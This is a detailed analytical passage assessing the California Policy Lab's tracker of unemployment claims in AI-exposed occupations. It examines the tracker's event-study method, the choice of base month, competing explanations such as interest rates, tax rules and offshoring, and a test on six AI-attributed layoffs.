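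The model compares percentage changes in claims, which can give a different result from comparing changes in the number of claims. If claims in both groups in the example had grown by 50 percent, β would be zero, even though the high-exposure group would have gained 6,500 claims and the low-exposure group only 1,250.

### Why there are no standard errors

A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance. Regression software usually calculates it from the differences between the data and the model's predictions. Two groups observed over the 89 months from January 2019 to May 2026 provide 178 observations, and the model also has 178 coefficients (a, b, 88 γs and 88 βs). The model therefore fits every observation exactly, leaving no differences from which to calculate a standard error.

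Hyman and colleagues acknowledge this and call the results "an accounting exercise" that describes the gap between groups without estimating the effect of ChatGPT. That is accurate, although their list of terms defines β as the "estimated impact of treatment." The model can't be used to separate ChatGPT's effect from other reasons the groups diverged.

Each β comes from hundreds or thousands of claims, but the number of independent groups matters more for estimating its uncertainty. In *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) review methods that compare one group's change with another's, and explain that the usual standard errors require many independent groups on each side. If one company lays off thousands of people in Santa Clara County, their claims don't count as thousands of independent observations.

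Roth and colleagues mention permutation tests as one option when there are few treated groups. The lab could calculate the same gap for each of California's 14 regions against the rest of the state and see where the Bay Area ranks. If every region were equally likely to rank first by chance, the Bay Area would do so about 7 percent of the time, so a first-place rank would be suggestive but would narrowly miss the usual 5 percent threshold. The test would also need to account for region size, because the gaps for small regions such as Humboldt would be erratic.

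### The six comparisons

The lab published six event studies, all using the potential measure. In each, the gap was persistently larger after November 2022 than in that month. The lab presents the gaps in charts, without a table of values.

| High-exposure claims from | Compared with | Gap also above its 2019 level? | Lab's comment on earlier trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area | Low-exposure claims from the Bay Area | Yes | Large dip during 2022 |
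| Bay Area | High-exposure claims from the rest of California | Yes | No confounding trend |
| Information and Professional Services | Low-exposure claims from the same industries | Yes | None |
| Information and Professional Services | High-exposure claims from all other industries | Yes | None |
| College graduates | Low-exposure claims from college graduates | Not stated | Earlier trend |
| College graduates | High-exposure claims from people without a degree | Yes | Large dip during 2022 |

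"College graduates" here includes people with a master's degree or PhD.

The comparison group stands in for what would have happened without AI. Attributing a gap to AI therefore requires assuming that the two groups' claims would otherwise have changed by the same percentage, which economists call the *parallel trends* assumption. This assumption is less plausible if the groups were already diverging before November 2022.

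Among graduates, high-exposure and low-exposure claims were already following different trends before ChatGPT's release. Hyman and colleagues say this makes a causal interpretation harder, but they don't find it surprising because the two groups work in very different jobs. A graduate who drives a truck, for example, is a poor comparison for one who writes software.

The low-exposure graduates are also a small group. Only 6.4 percent of new low-exposure claims came from people with a degree, compared with 46 percent of high-exposure claims. At the spring 2026 rate, that was roughly 3,300 claims a month, compared with 24,000. An extra 330 claims a month would raise the index by about 10 points for low-exposure graduates but only about 1.4 points for high-exposure graduates. So random changes among low-exposure graduates could easily widen or narrow the gap between the two groups.

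Comparing graduates with less educated workers in high-exposure occupations avoids this small group, but the gap dipped in 2022. A similar dip appears when the lab compares high-exposure with low-exposure claims within the Bay Area. Hyman and colleagues think both dips probably reflect additional claims in the comparison groups. If those claims were still falling to a normal level after November 2022, the gap would have widened even if high-exposure claims hadn't increased. The lab could test this by repeating the comparison with new claims only, but it hasn't published such a test.

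Hyman and colleagues consider the comparison of high-exposure claims in the Bay Area with those in the rest of the state "some of the strongest evidence." The two series have no confounding trend before ChatGPT's release, and both contain many claims. But both groups come from highly exposed occupations, so the comparison shows that something changed in the Bay Area but doesn't show that exposed workers fared worse than others.

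Dana, the invented billing agent from Fresno, belongs to the comparison group, so if a chatbot replaced her, her claim would shrink the gap. If AI displaced exposed workers at the same rate everywhere in California, the gap would be zero. The comparison can show AI-related job loss only if AI affected the Bay Area earlier or more severely than the rest of the state. The lab expects this because the region is a center of AI development and early adoption, but a slump in the local technology industry would also produce a gap.

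Combining the two Bay Area comparisons would remove the effect of a slump that hit all Bay Area workers equally, though not one that mainly affected the area's office workers. Suppose the high-exposure index is 140 in the Bay Area and 110 elsewhere, and the low-exposure index is 115 in the Bay Area and 105 elsewhere. The gap between exposure groups is then 25 points in the Bay Area and 5 points elsewhere, a difference of 20. The lab hasn't published this calculation, but the dashboard has claims by region and exposure group.

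Even parallel trends before November 2022 would not prove that the groups would have kept moving in parallel afterward without AI. Roth and colleagues repeat an example from other researchers in which boys' and girls' average heights rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge, though bar mitzvahs, which boys have at 13, don't cause the divergence. They also warn that tests for differences in earlier trends often miss real ones. They describe a method that calculates how large a later departure from parallel trends would have to be, relative to the largest earlier one, to account for a result. Reporting that figure would be more informative than the lab's verbal descriptions of earlier trends.

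### How the base month affects the results

Because β is always zero in November 2022, the charts can make it look as if the changes began then. The following invented figures show how much the choice of base month can matter.

| Claims per month (invented) | Spring 2022 | November 2022 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High exposure | 10,000 | 12,500 | 15,000 |
| Low exposure | 10,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
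| Gap with November 2022 as base | −20 | 0 | +10 |
| Gap with spring 2022 as base | 0 | +25 | +40 |

The gap in May 2026 is four times as large when measured from spring 2022 as when measured from November 2022, but most of the larger gap opened before ChatGPT's release. When November 2022 is the base, that earlier increase appears as a dip below zero. The dips in two of the lab's comparisons could therefore mean that high-exposure claims were already catching up with the comparison group in 2022, whether or not additional claims were the reason.

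An unusually low base period can also make claims look persistently higher afterward. If a group's claims from September to November 2022 were 5 percent below normal by chance, its index would be about 5 percent too high in every later month. The lab guards against this error by checking the gap against 2019. Five of the six comparisons pass that check. The lab doesn't give a result for the sixth, which compares high-exposure and low-exposure graduates.

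National data suggest that the choice of base date matters. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) examines the share of workers in each broad occupation group who were receiving unemployment benefits. In the occupations most exposed to language models, this share reached a low in early 2022, began rising months before ChatGPT's release, and then leveled off. A November 2022 base therefore falls partway through the increase.

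When they dated the effect of AI to ChatGPT's release in November 2022 without accounting for rising interest rates, they found a large increase afterward. Once they accounted for interest rates, the remaining increase was no longer statistically significant.

California partly departs from the national pattern. Frank and colleagues list it among a few states where the share of computer and mathematical workers on benefits rose after ChatGPT's release, and they write that timing alone can't rule out a contribution from AI there. This fits the lab's findings for technology workers, but California is also one of four states that account for most of the gaps in Frank and colleagues' data.

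November 2022 may also be too early a base month. ChatGPT's release made language models widely known, but their abilities improved gradually before and after it, and many employers adopted them years later. With July 2023 as the base, the index of high-exposure claims from bachelor's graduates would be about 73 in May 2026 instead of 123. Some of the drop since July 2023 is probably seasonal, but the choice of base month still affects whether claims appear "elevated", as the lab describes them, or down by more than a quarter.

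Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, avoid relying on a single starting date by comparing the summer of 2026 with earlier summers, which also removes most of the seasonal pattern. They suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which workplaces used AI widely enough for its effects on recent graduates to be detectable. Unlike the lab, they use individual responses to the Current Population Survey, so they can test whether a gap is statistically significant. They found no statistically significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates relative to either older graduates or young workers without a degree.

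## Separating AI from other causes of job loss

The tracker shows whose unemployment claims rose, by how much and when, but it does not identify the cause. Anyone who attributes a rise to AI has to infer that from comparisons between groups and over time.

Hyman and colleagues mostly respect this limit. They write that nobody can definitively attribute the rise to AI "without information on firm-specific AI adoption." But they also write that the average exposure score of Bay Area claimants, which was still high in May 2026, "indicates AI-related developments have played a role in elevated UI claims." The high average doesn't show this, because it would also stay high if technology companies kept laying off programmers for some other reason.

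### The case for an AI effect

The argument for an AI effect is based on where unemployment claims rose and how long the increase lasted. If AI were displacing workers, job losses should start in places and industries that adopted it early, among people whose tasks it does well. Claims did rise in the Bay Area, in technology industries and among graduates in occupations exposed to AI.

The rise also lasted. In May 2026, high-exposure claims from bachelor's graduates were still about 3,000 a month above their November 2022 level, long after companies that hired too many people in 2021 could have corrected the mistake. Hyman and colleagues say such a long rise is hard to explain without AI, though they don't rule out other causes.

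How long the rise in claims lasted is better evidence of whether AI caused it than where it happened, because many things that hurt technology companies would raise claims in the same places. Hyman and colleagues cite figures that put business adoption of AI below 10 percent in 2022 and above 50 percent by February 2026. If layoffs had grown along with adoption, claims should have been highest in 2026. Instead, the extra claims from bachelor's graduates fell from about 9,000 a month in July 2023 to 3,000 in May 2026, though part of that drop is probably seasonal.

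The AI effect can grow while the total shrinks if the effect of another cause shrinks by more. The totals below come from the lab's rounded figures, and the two ways of dividing them are invented.

| Extra monthly claims compared with November 2022 | July 2023 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| Version A: technology slump only | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| Version B: technology slump | 9,000 | 500 |
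| Version B: AI | 0 | 2,500 |

The tracker would look the same whether AI had no effect or was causing most of the extra unemployment claims, with its role growing.

### What the timing shows

AI probably caused little of the July 2023 peak in claims from these graduates. The peak came eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. For AI to have caused most of it, employers would have had to buy the new tools, reorganize work around them and lay people off in that time, using models far weaker than today's. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, calls similar timing in young workers' employment "somewhat surprising" because AI models could do so little in 2022. After the peak, claims fell even as the models improved.

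In the Bay Area, claimants' average exposure score began rising several months before ChatGPT's release. Because the lab plots three-month averages, the real increase may have started earlier. Hyman and colleagues accept that the early part of the rise may reflect technology trends that have less to do with AI.

An earlier AI tool, GitHub Copilot, might explain the early rise in unemployment. It suggests computer code as a programmer types, and it became publicly available in June 2022. Frank and colleagues doubt that it mattered much, because unemployment also rose early in office, legal and architecture occupations across the country. That argument is weaker for the Bay Area score, which depends heavily on programmers. Still, an autocomplete tool seems unlikely to have put many programmers out of work within a few months.

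Employers might also have cut jobs because they expected AI to do the work later. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers showed employers evidence of how much white-collar work AI could automate. The employers raised their estimates but did not change their hiring plans. The result is some evidence against this explanation, although the executives who ordered the largest technology layoffs may think differently from a typical employer.

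Frank and colleagues also argue that unemployment in exposed occupations leveled off nationally after 2022 while AI spread, which they find hard to reconcile with AI as the cause of the rise. Their data end in October 2025, and they caution that the result is not a forecast. Other causes could also have started the rise, with AI replacing them as the cause later.

### What each cause should look like

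The table gives the pattern that each cause would probably produce if it acted alone. These are judgments, not measured effects.

| Cause | Timing | Region | Industry | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doing the work | Grows as employers adopt better tools | Bay Area first, then elsewhere | Technology first, then finance, law and others | Exposed jobs, including clerks and customer service agents |
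| End of the pandemic technology boom | Starts in 2022 and fades once companies have cut back | Bay Area | Technology | Most jobs at technology companies, especially recruiters |
| Higher interest rates | Starts after March 2022 and eases after late 2024 | Start-up centers and areas with much construction | Technology, real estate, construction | Many, including low-exposure building trades |
| Tax rule on research spending | Strongest around 2023 and fades after mid-2025 | Bay Area | Software and research-heavy companies | Developers, engineers and scientists |
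| Offshoring | Gradual, with no clear start | Anywhere with office work | Technology, finance, call centers | Desk jobs that people can do remotely |
| Cuts to pay for AI | Grows with AI spending | Bay Area | Large technology companies | Any job at those companies, exposed or not |

Most of these causes should show up in the Bay Area and technology figures, so those figures do little to distinguish among them. Comparing occupations could help more. Customer service agents and office clerks are highly exposed to AI, but the research tax rule should hardly affect them, and neither should a technology slump, except at technology companies. Many of these workers have no degree, and Hyman and colleagues found that high-exposure claims rose less among people without a degree than among graduates. That fits a problem centered on technology jobs better than a broad AI effect.

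The lab could check this more directly by comparing claims from computer jobs and bookkeeping jobs month by month, since the two have different occupation codes in the claims records. The dashboard shows only the three exposure groups.

### The pandemic and technology hiring

RAND economist Jeffrey Wenger objects that the country was still recovering from the pandemic when the report's spikes in claims occurred. He told Route Fifty that disruptions such as a nationwide recession and work-from-home orders probably contributed to unemployment, and he urged policymakers not to draw strong links between AI and particular outcomes.

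Wenger's objection is strong for 2023. The hiring boom that followed the recession is a good explanation for that year's layoffs. Technology companies expanded quickly while people worked and shopped from home. According to Frank and colleagues, job postings for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. A wave of layoffs in 2023 would be expected after that. The recession itself is a poor explanation, since it ended in April 2020 and the lab leaves the recession months out of its charts.

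Hyman did not answer Wenger directly, but much of Wenger's point was already in the June report. According to the report, the 2023 rise "likely reflects broader post-pandemic labor market dynamics," but such factors less easily explain why it persisted. Wenger's published remarks don't address its persistence.

The industry figures offer some support for both overhiring and AI displacement as explanations. High-exposure claims in Information returned to their earlier level, as would be expected once companies had shed the extra staff they hired. AI displacement would be expected to keep those claims high, since the industry includes software publishers and media companies. Claims in Professional Services stayed elevated, which past overhiring does not explain well.

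Weak hiring could explain some of the persistence in unemployment claims without AI. When laid-off programmers can't find another job quickly, more of them file for benefits, so claims can stay high after layoffs return to normal. In June 2026, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management argued that entry-level workers are struggling because employers are hiring few people, according to Fortune (2026). If AI is one reason for the weak hiring, though, it would still be contributing to the high claims.

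National studies suggest that the technology industry accounts for only part of the job loss, at least among young workers. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), Jacob Dominski and Yong Suk Lee found lower employment among people under 30 in occupations whose AI exposure had risen more. The estimate changed little when they dropped computer and mathematical occupations, which accounted for only 2 percent of it. The lab could run a similar test by removing Information and Professional Services from the graduates' claims, but it hasn't published one.

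### Higher interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and distant profits less valuable to investors, which hurts young technology companies in particular.

Frank and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for this explanation. Workers in highly exposed occupations are typically 20 to 80 percent less likely to be on unemployment benefits than workers in barely exposed ones. This advantage shrank quickly from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. In their model, an interest rate of 5 percent accounts for most of the change. Adding separate terms for the period after ChatGPT's release explains less than 0.1 percent more of the variation in unemployment risk.

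This is a close fit, but interest rates rose steeply only once in the years Frank and colleagues studied. The technology boom ended and the research tax rule took effect at about the same time, so the interest-rate term could also reflect those changes. The researchers say they can't separate these causes.

The tracker's own figures fit the interest-rate explanation less well. The Federal Reserve raised rates to their peak in July 2023 and kept them there until September 2024, but graduates' high-exposure claims began falling from their peak in the summer of 2023. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because layoffs can lag both rises and falls in rates, and claims usually fall after July. Higher rates also hurt construction, where most jobs have low AI exposure, so they should have raised low-exposure claims too. That makes it harder for rates alone to explain the gap between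 exposure groups in the Bay Area.

Economists have argued about interest rates mostly in response to another study, in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford used payroll records to show a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Google economists attributed the fall to interest rates, according to Fortune, and the Economic Innovation Group (2026) published a critique by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet. Frank and colleagues also cite researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who found that job postings in exposed occupations began to decline before ChatGPT's release and fell about as much for senior roles as for junior ones.

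Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that interest rates affect overall employment but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) adds that the pattern remains after controlling for interest rates and remote work and excluding the technology industry. By August 2026, the employment gap for young workers had widened to 19 percent, according to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). Frank and colleagues counter that the gap shrinks after controlling for education, which would fit a bad job market for new graduates in general.

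The Stanford reply is fairly convincing about entry-level jobs, because higher interest rates should also have hurt older workers in the same occupations. It gives much less support to the AI explanation of the tracker's figures, because it depends on a difference between younger and older workers. In California, high-exposure claims rose about equally in every age group on the lab's chart.

### The tax treatment of software and research

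Companies used to deduct what they spent on research, including software developers' salaries, in the year they spent it. Starting with the 2022 tax year, Section 174 of the federal tax code required them to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years.

Suppose a software company took in $10 million and spent all of it on developers. Under the old rule, it had no taxable profit. The new rule spread the deduction over five years and treated the spending as starting at midyear, so the company could deduct only $1 million in the first year. At the federal rate of 21 percent, it owed $1.89 million in tax on the other $9 million, although it had made no money. An owner facing that bill might well lay off developers.

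Companies filed their first returns under the tax rule in 2023, which fits the timing of the peak in claims. The rule could have added to that year's technology layoffs, but Frank and colleagues call this explanation a hypothesis and know of no peer-reviewed estimate of the rule's effect on employment. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, so the rule is an unlikely reason for new layoffs in 2026. It also can't explain job losses among customer service agents, except at companies that cut staff in every role.

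### Offshoring

Offshoring is the hardest cause of job loss to distinguish from AI using claims data. The easiest work to move abroad is work people do at a computer and send in remotely, and language models tend to be good at the same work. If Dana's employer, the internet provider in Fresno, moved its billing calls to Manila, her claim would look the same as if a chatbot had replaced her. Timing doesn't help much either, because offshoring has no obvious starting date.

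Neither Hyman and colleagues nor Frank and colleagues mention offshoring among their alternative explanations. The closest evidence comes from studies that control for remote work, since a job that can be done from home can often be done from another country. The Stanford finding about young workers still holds with this control, so offshoring is less likely to explain the whole gap, but remote work is only a rough proxy for offshoring. Dominski and Lee also warn that controlling for remote work can remove part of a real AI effect, because AI may change how much people work remotely.

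The research tax rule should have discouraged some offshoring, because companies had to spread the cost of foreign research over 15 years instead of five. The rule doesn't apply to call centers or bookkeeping. To test the offshoring explanation properly, researchers would need to know whether the employers that laid off Californians were hiring for the same jobs abroad.

### Cuts to pay for AI

A company may lay people off to free up money for chips and data centers, even though AI can't do their work. These layoffs would not have happened without AI, so AI caused them in the sense used for Dana. But AI has not replaced the workers. Their tasks may still need doing, and the company may hire again when that spending falls.

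The exposure scores are poor at identifying such cuts. A company that needs cash may close a hardware project, cut its recruiters or cancel an office lease, regardless of what a language model can do. Most employees at a large software company have highly exposed jobs, so their claims would mostly count as high-exposure. The tracker would then seem to show that AI had taken over their work, when their employer had cut their jobs to free up money for AI.

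The lab compared high-exposure with low-exposure claims within technology industries and found a lasting gap. This is some evidence against the explanation that companies cut evenly across jobs, but not against the explanation that they protected certain jobs and sacrificed others. The lab has not compared companies by how much they spend on AI. That comparison would be a useful way to test whether claims rose more at the companies that spend the most, and whether claims at those companies rose in jobs that AI can't do.

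### AI losses without a rise in high-exposure claims

The tracker can also miss a real AI effect when it takes the form of reduced hiring, because people who were never hired have no layoff to report. According to Frank and colleagues, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford payroll paper, attributes the gap for young workers to reduced hiring, not to more people leaving their jobs.

In the lab's June report, Hyman and colleagues write that they extend the research on headcounts by showing that layoffs, as well as slower hiring, contributed to the declines. But if the young workers' losses came through hiring, the layoffs in California are a separate development among mostly older people. In that case, the layoffs don't explain the payroll finding, which also can't be used to show that AI caused the layoffs.

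*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways young people's employment could fall: employers recruit fewer of them, leave vacancies unfilled, or end their jobs sooner. Only the last would normally lead to unemployment claims.

Freelancers' losses don't appear in the tracker either. Research reviewed in *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) found that demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 percent.

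AI can also cause layoffs in the moderate-exposure group. An employer might use it for 40 percent of a team's work and then need seven people instead of ten. Suppose AI caused 3,000 extra claims a month, split evenly between high-exposure and moderate-exposure occupations. High-exposure claims would rise about 3 percent from their October 2026 level, instead of the 6 percent expected if all the extra claims came from that group. None of the lab's six event studies includes moderate-exposure claims, so users would have to look for the moderate-exposure half in the dashboard's charts.

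### What would separate the causes

Offshoring and AI affect many of the same occupations, so better exposure scores would not show which one caused a job loss. Researchers need records of which employers adopted AI, when, and for what work. They could then link those records to claims from each employer's former workers. The lab has already matched claims to employers for its test on six announced layoffs, so it mainly lacks the adoption records.

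With both records, researchers could compare jobs exposed to AI with other jobs, at employers that adopted AI and at similar employers that didn't.

| Change in yearly claims per 1,000 workers | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers that adopted AI | +8 | +3 | 5 |
| Similar employers that did not | +4 | +2 | 2 |

The estimated effect is 5 − 2 = 3 extra claims per 1,000 workers. Comparing jobs within the same employer controls for problems that affect the whole company, such as a lost contract. Comparing employers that adopted AI with other employers controls for problems that affect AI-exposed jobs everywhere, such as higher interest rates.

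This would be far better evidence than the tracker can provide, but it would still have gaps. An employer might adopt AI and move work abroad in the same year, so the records should also cover foreign hiring. Companies that choose to adopt AI may already be growing faster or cutting costs harder than the rest. The comparison would also understate AI-related job losses if adopters took customers from their competitors, because the resulting layoffs would occur at employers that didn't adopt AI.

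To help separate AI from other causes of job loss, the California Policy Lab's wider project on AI and work plans to use job postings to identify which companies are adopting AI, and to compare what happens to claimants from high-exposure and low-exposure occupations. Job postings will miss companies that buy a chatbot but never advertise for anyone with AI skills. The Sloan Foundation describes a UCLA study of AI adoption that will use 20 years of worker and company records from California's unemployment insurance system. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Using Longitudinal Worker and Firm Data* lists a $179,417 grant to von Wachter for research with the same system, focused on workers in AI, science and engineering. The lab has not yet published results from its project.

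Other researchers have better records of adoption but link them to something other than claims:

- Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues are connecting company surveys about AI to workers' annual tax forms. Their slides for *Labor, Despite AI* report that exposed workers gained relative to others, using surveys from 2022 and 2023. The link to the 2024 and 2025 surveys was still pending.
- Germán Reyes and Joaquín Serrano will use Ramp's data on AI spending by more than 25,000 businesses, according to the Russell Sage Foundation. They will add up the spending by local labor market before linking it to employment records, so they won't see whether the companies that bought AI were the ones that laid people off.
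- Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger count a company as an adopter if it advertises jobs dedicated to generative AI. They found that junior employment fell at adopters relative to other companies from 2023. Frank and colleagues consider this the closest existing design to the one they want, but point out that junior employment had already started to flatten in mid-2022.

California is unusually well placed to fill the gap because it already holds the unemployment claims and knows who the claimants' employers were. It could ask larger employers when they began using AI and for which jobs, then share the answers with the lab under the same privacy rules as the claims. Employers would have less reason to be guarded about whether they use AI than about whether it had eliminated jobs.

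## Testing the tracker on six layoffs attributed to AI

Hyman and colleagues checked whether unemployment claims pick up AI-related layoffs by examining six large employers that had publicly announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs. Claims from these employers' workers jumped in the week of the layoffs, and a disproportionate number came from occupations highly exposed to AI. The test is good evidence that claims respond quickly to a mass layoff, but it can't show that the tracker distinguishes layoffs caused by AI from others.

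### How the lab ran the test

The researchers started with a list of technology layoff announcements. They used company statements and press coverage to find out why each employer was cutting staff, and picked six layoffs where AI adoption was a more plausible reason than general cost-cutting. The six layoffs took place between March 2024 and April 2025.

Hyman and colleagues don't name the six employers or explain how they judged plausibility. Privacy rules prevent them from publishing unemployment claims for any single employer. Naming the employers might not break those rules, because the layoff announcements were already public, and it would let others check whether AI was a plausible reason in each case.

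The lab took the planned date of each layoff from the employer's WARN notice. The Cleveland Fed's *Assessing Layoffs in Four Midwestern States during the Pandemic Recession* summarizes the federal rules. Employers with at least 100 full-time workers must generally give 60 days' notice before closing a site where 50 or more people will lose their jobs, or before a mass layoff. A mass layoff means at least 500 job losses, or 50 to 499 if that is at least a third of the workforce. California's law also covers some smaller employers.

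For each employer, the lab counted initial claims from ten weeks before the planned layoff date to ten weeks after it. It then plotted the six layoffs on one chart, with the week of each layoff as week 0. Before week 0, claims ran at around 100 a week, which the lab attributes to normal turnover. They rose sharply in week 0 and stayed above that level in the following weeks. The chart seems to add the six employers together, in which case the average before the layoffs was about 17 claims a week per employer.

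The chart also divides claims by observed exposure. The lab counts claims at or above the usual cut-off as high and combines the rest into one "low-medium" group.

### The 58 percent filing rate

After adjusting for normal turnover, the lab estimates that roughly 58 percent of the affected employees filed for benefits within ten weeks. It doesn't give a formula, but the calculation was presumably close to this:

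> filing rate = (claims in the ten weeks − usual claims in ten weeks) ÷ employees laid off

Suppose an employer whose workers normally file 20 claims a week lays off 1,000 people, and 780 claims follow in the next ten weeks. About 200 of those would have come in anyway, so the filing rate is (780 − 200) ÷ 1,000, or 58 percent.

This figure is believable. The Cleveland Fed's *Layoffs during COVID-19* (2020) cites a 2009 estimate that only about half of laid-off workers file for unemployment benefits, and notes that the share who file rose during the 2007–09 recession.

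The 58 percent figure may not apply to other layoffs. *Employers and Unemployment Insurance Take-Up* (Lachowska, Sorkin and Woodbury, 2025) found that employers substantially affect whether their former workers claim benefits, and that low-wage workers claim less often than median-wage workers. The lab's figure is an average over six employers, so the rate could have been 40 percent at one and 75 percent at another.

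WARN notices may also affect whether people file. Two months' warning gives workers time to find another job before they need benefits, which would lower the filing rate. But employers must also notify the state's unit for displaced workers, which could raise the rate by helping people learn about benefits. Workers at a small company may get no such notice. The notices also count planned layoffs, so if the lab used those numbers and some employers cut fewer jobs than planned, the rate among people who lost their jobs was higher than 58 percent.

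### What the spike establishes

The most useful result is that many people applied right away, since claims would be a poor early signal if most had waited a month or two. It is also somewhat reassuring that the occupation codes, though broad and outdated, were good enough to put many of these workers in the high-exposure group. The lab could check the codes more closely against the job titles that employers often list in their WARN notices.

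The test doesn't establish Hyman and colleagues' further claim that the tracker is "sufficiently sensitive" to pick up job losses that AI causes, because the test didn't use the tracker's public figures. The researchers already knew which employers to look at and when the layoffs would happen, so they could compare each spike in claims with a quiet baseline. The public dashboard shows claims only for the whole state or for large groups, without employer names.

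The highest mark on the chart's scale is 600 claims a week, about 500 above the usual level. Statewide, high-exposure claims on the observed measure were about 15,000 a week from July to September 2026. Even if all 500 extra claims were high-exposure, they would have added only about 3 percent to that weekly total. The chart lines up the layoffs at week 0, but they were spread over 13 months, so each one's effect on the statewide count would usually have been much smaller.

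The lab could run a fairer test by giving the statewide series to analysts who don't know when the six layoffs took place and asking them to pick out the months. They would probably do little better than chance. Hyman and colleagues almost concede this when they add that such effects are not yet large enough to detect in statewide trends.

In its answers to common questions, the California Policy Lab claims more narrowly that the tracker can detect "known AI-related displacement episodes in near real time." Even for a known layoff, the WARN notice usually comes first. If an employer laid off 1,000 people on 1 September 2026 and gave the full 60 days' notice, the state would have learned of the plan by 3 July, 15 weeks before the September claims figures came out on 15 October. *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss*, a Cleveland Fed working paper, found that the number of workers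 covered by WARN notices rises and falls before a state's initial claims do. The tracker adds more information about layoffs too small to require a notice, but the six-employer test includes none.

### The missing comparison

Statisticians judge a detection method by its *sensitivity*, or how often it picks up real cases, and its *specificity*, or how often it correctly rules out the others. Every layoff in the lab's test was supposed to be a real case of AI-related job loss, so the test could not measure specificity.

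Layoffs unrelated to AI could look the same. If Dana's employer closed its call center after a merger, claims would jump in week 0 and most would count as high-exposure.

The problem is greater for technology companies, where most jobs are highly exposed. Suppose a software company with 800 high-exposure employees and 200 others lays off a fifth of its staff by lottery. On average, it cuts 160 high-exposure workers and 40 others. If both groups file claims at the same rate, 80 percent of the resulting claims are high-exposure, although exposure played no part in the choice. That share should be compared with the company's own workforce, which was also 80 percent high-exposure. It would look strikingly high next to the share for all initial claims in 2023–25, which Hyman and colleagues report was 38 percent on the observed measure.

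Hyman and colleagues call the high-exposure share for the six layoffs disproportionate, but they don't give the share or say what they compared it with. The observed measure leans toward software jobs, which probably also raised the share, so the lab should repeat the test with the potential measure.

The test has no control group of layoffs that employers attributed to something other than AI, such as a merger, a lost contract or a move to another state. To build one, the lab would need to match each of the six employers with another of similar size in the same industry that cut staff at around the same time. It could then compare the extra claims from each employer with the mix of jobs that employer had before the layoff. The following figures are invented.

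| Possible result | High-exposure share of workforce, both sets | High-exposure share of extra claims, AI-attributed layoffs | High-exposure share of extra claims, matched layoffs | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 76% | 75% | Exposed workers were no more likely to lose their jobs in either set |
| B | 75% | 90% | 90% | Employers cut exposed jobs first, whatever reason they gave |
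| C | 75% | 90% | 76% | Employers cut exposed jobs first mainly when they cited AI |

Only result C would support the lab's reading. It still wouldn't prove that AI took over the work, because employers that cite AI might also be moving exposed jobs abroad. Result A or B would mean that a spike in high-exposure claims indicates little more than layoffs at companies with many office workers.

Six pairs is also a very small sample, and a larger one would be much better. If the employer's stated reason made no difference, each AI-attributed layoff would have an even chance of producing a higher share than its match. All six would do so by chance 1.6 percent of the time (1 in 64), and at least five would do so 11 percent of the time (7 in 64). To meet the usual 5 percent threshold, the AI-attributed layoff would therefore have to have the higher share in every pair.

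The federal government used to collect records that would have suited this comparison. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Mass Layoff Statistics*, the program covered every establishment with at least 50 initial unemployment claims against it in five weeks, until budget cuts ended the program in 2013. The bureau says state agencies contacted the private nonfarm employers among these establishments and, if the job losses lasted at least 31 days, asked how many people had lost their jobs and why. *Table 2. Reason for layoff* groups the answers under headings such as insufficient demand, reorganization, cost control and "automation/technological advances."

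The program used claims to find layoffs and relied on employers to explain them. California could apply the same 50-claim rule to its own records and ask employers whether AI was a reason for each layoff. Their answers may not always be reliable, but the state would at least have selected the layoffs attributed to AI and the other layoffs in the same way.

### How large a layoff would have to be

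To get a sense of what the statewide figures could detect, suppose employers lay off 10,000 high-exposure workers at the start of a month, and 58 percent of them file claims at an even pace over ten weeks. That makes 5,800 claims, or 580 a week. At about 4.35 weeks a month, the layoffs add about 2,500 high-exposure claims a month, or 5 percent of the potential measure's monthly total of about 50,000.

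The three-month average in the California Policy Lab's updates would rise by only a third as much in the first month, about 840 claims or 1.7 percent. Of the four changes the lab reported from July to October 2026, all but September's 4.4 percent fall were smaller than that.

People probably wouldn't file at an even pace, since claims from the six employers spiked in the first week. But even if all 5,800 claims came in the first month, the average would rise by about 1,900, or 3.9 percent, which is less than September's fall.

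Much of September's fall may have been seasonal, so it could overstate how much the figures vary for other reasons. If laid-off workers filed their claims evenly, about 27,000 people would have to lose their jobs at once to change the average in one month by as much as it fell in September. Only about 8,300 would have to do so to match October's seasonally adjusted change. Good seasonal adjustment could therefore make the tracker considerably more sensitive, though one adjusted change is not enough to show how much the figures normally vary.

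A layoff is also easier to see in a smaller group. In May 2026, people with a bachelor's degree filed about 16,000 high-exposure claims. If all 10,000 workers in the example had bachelor's degrees, that group's monthly claims would rise by about 16 percent.

The same 10,000 job losses would be much harder to see if they were spread over a year. About 830 people would lose their jobs each month, and about 480 of them would file, for a total of nearly 6,000 over the year. Their claims would raise high-exposure claims by 1 percent and move the three-month average by no more than about 160 from one update to the next. The smallest change in the lab's four updates was about 500, so no month would look unusual.

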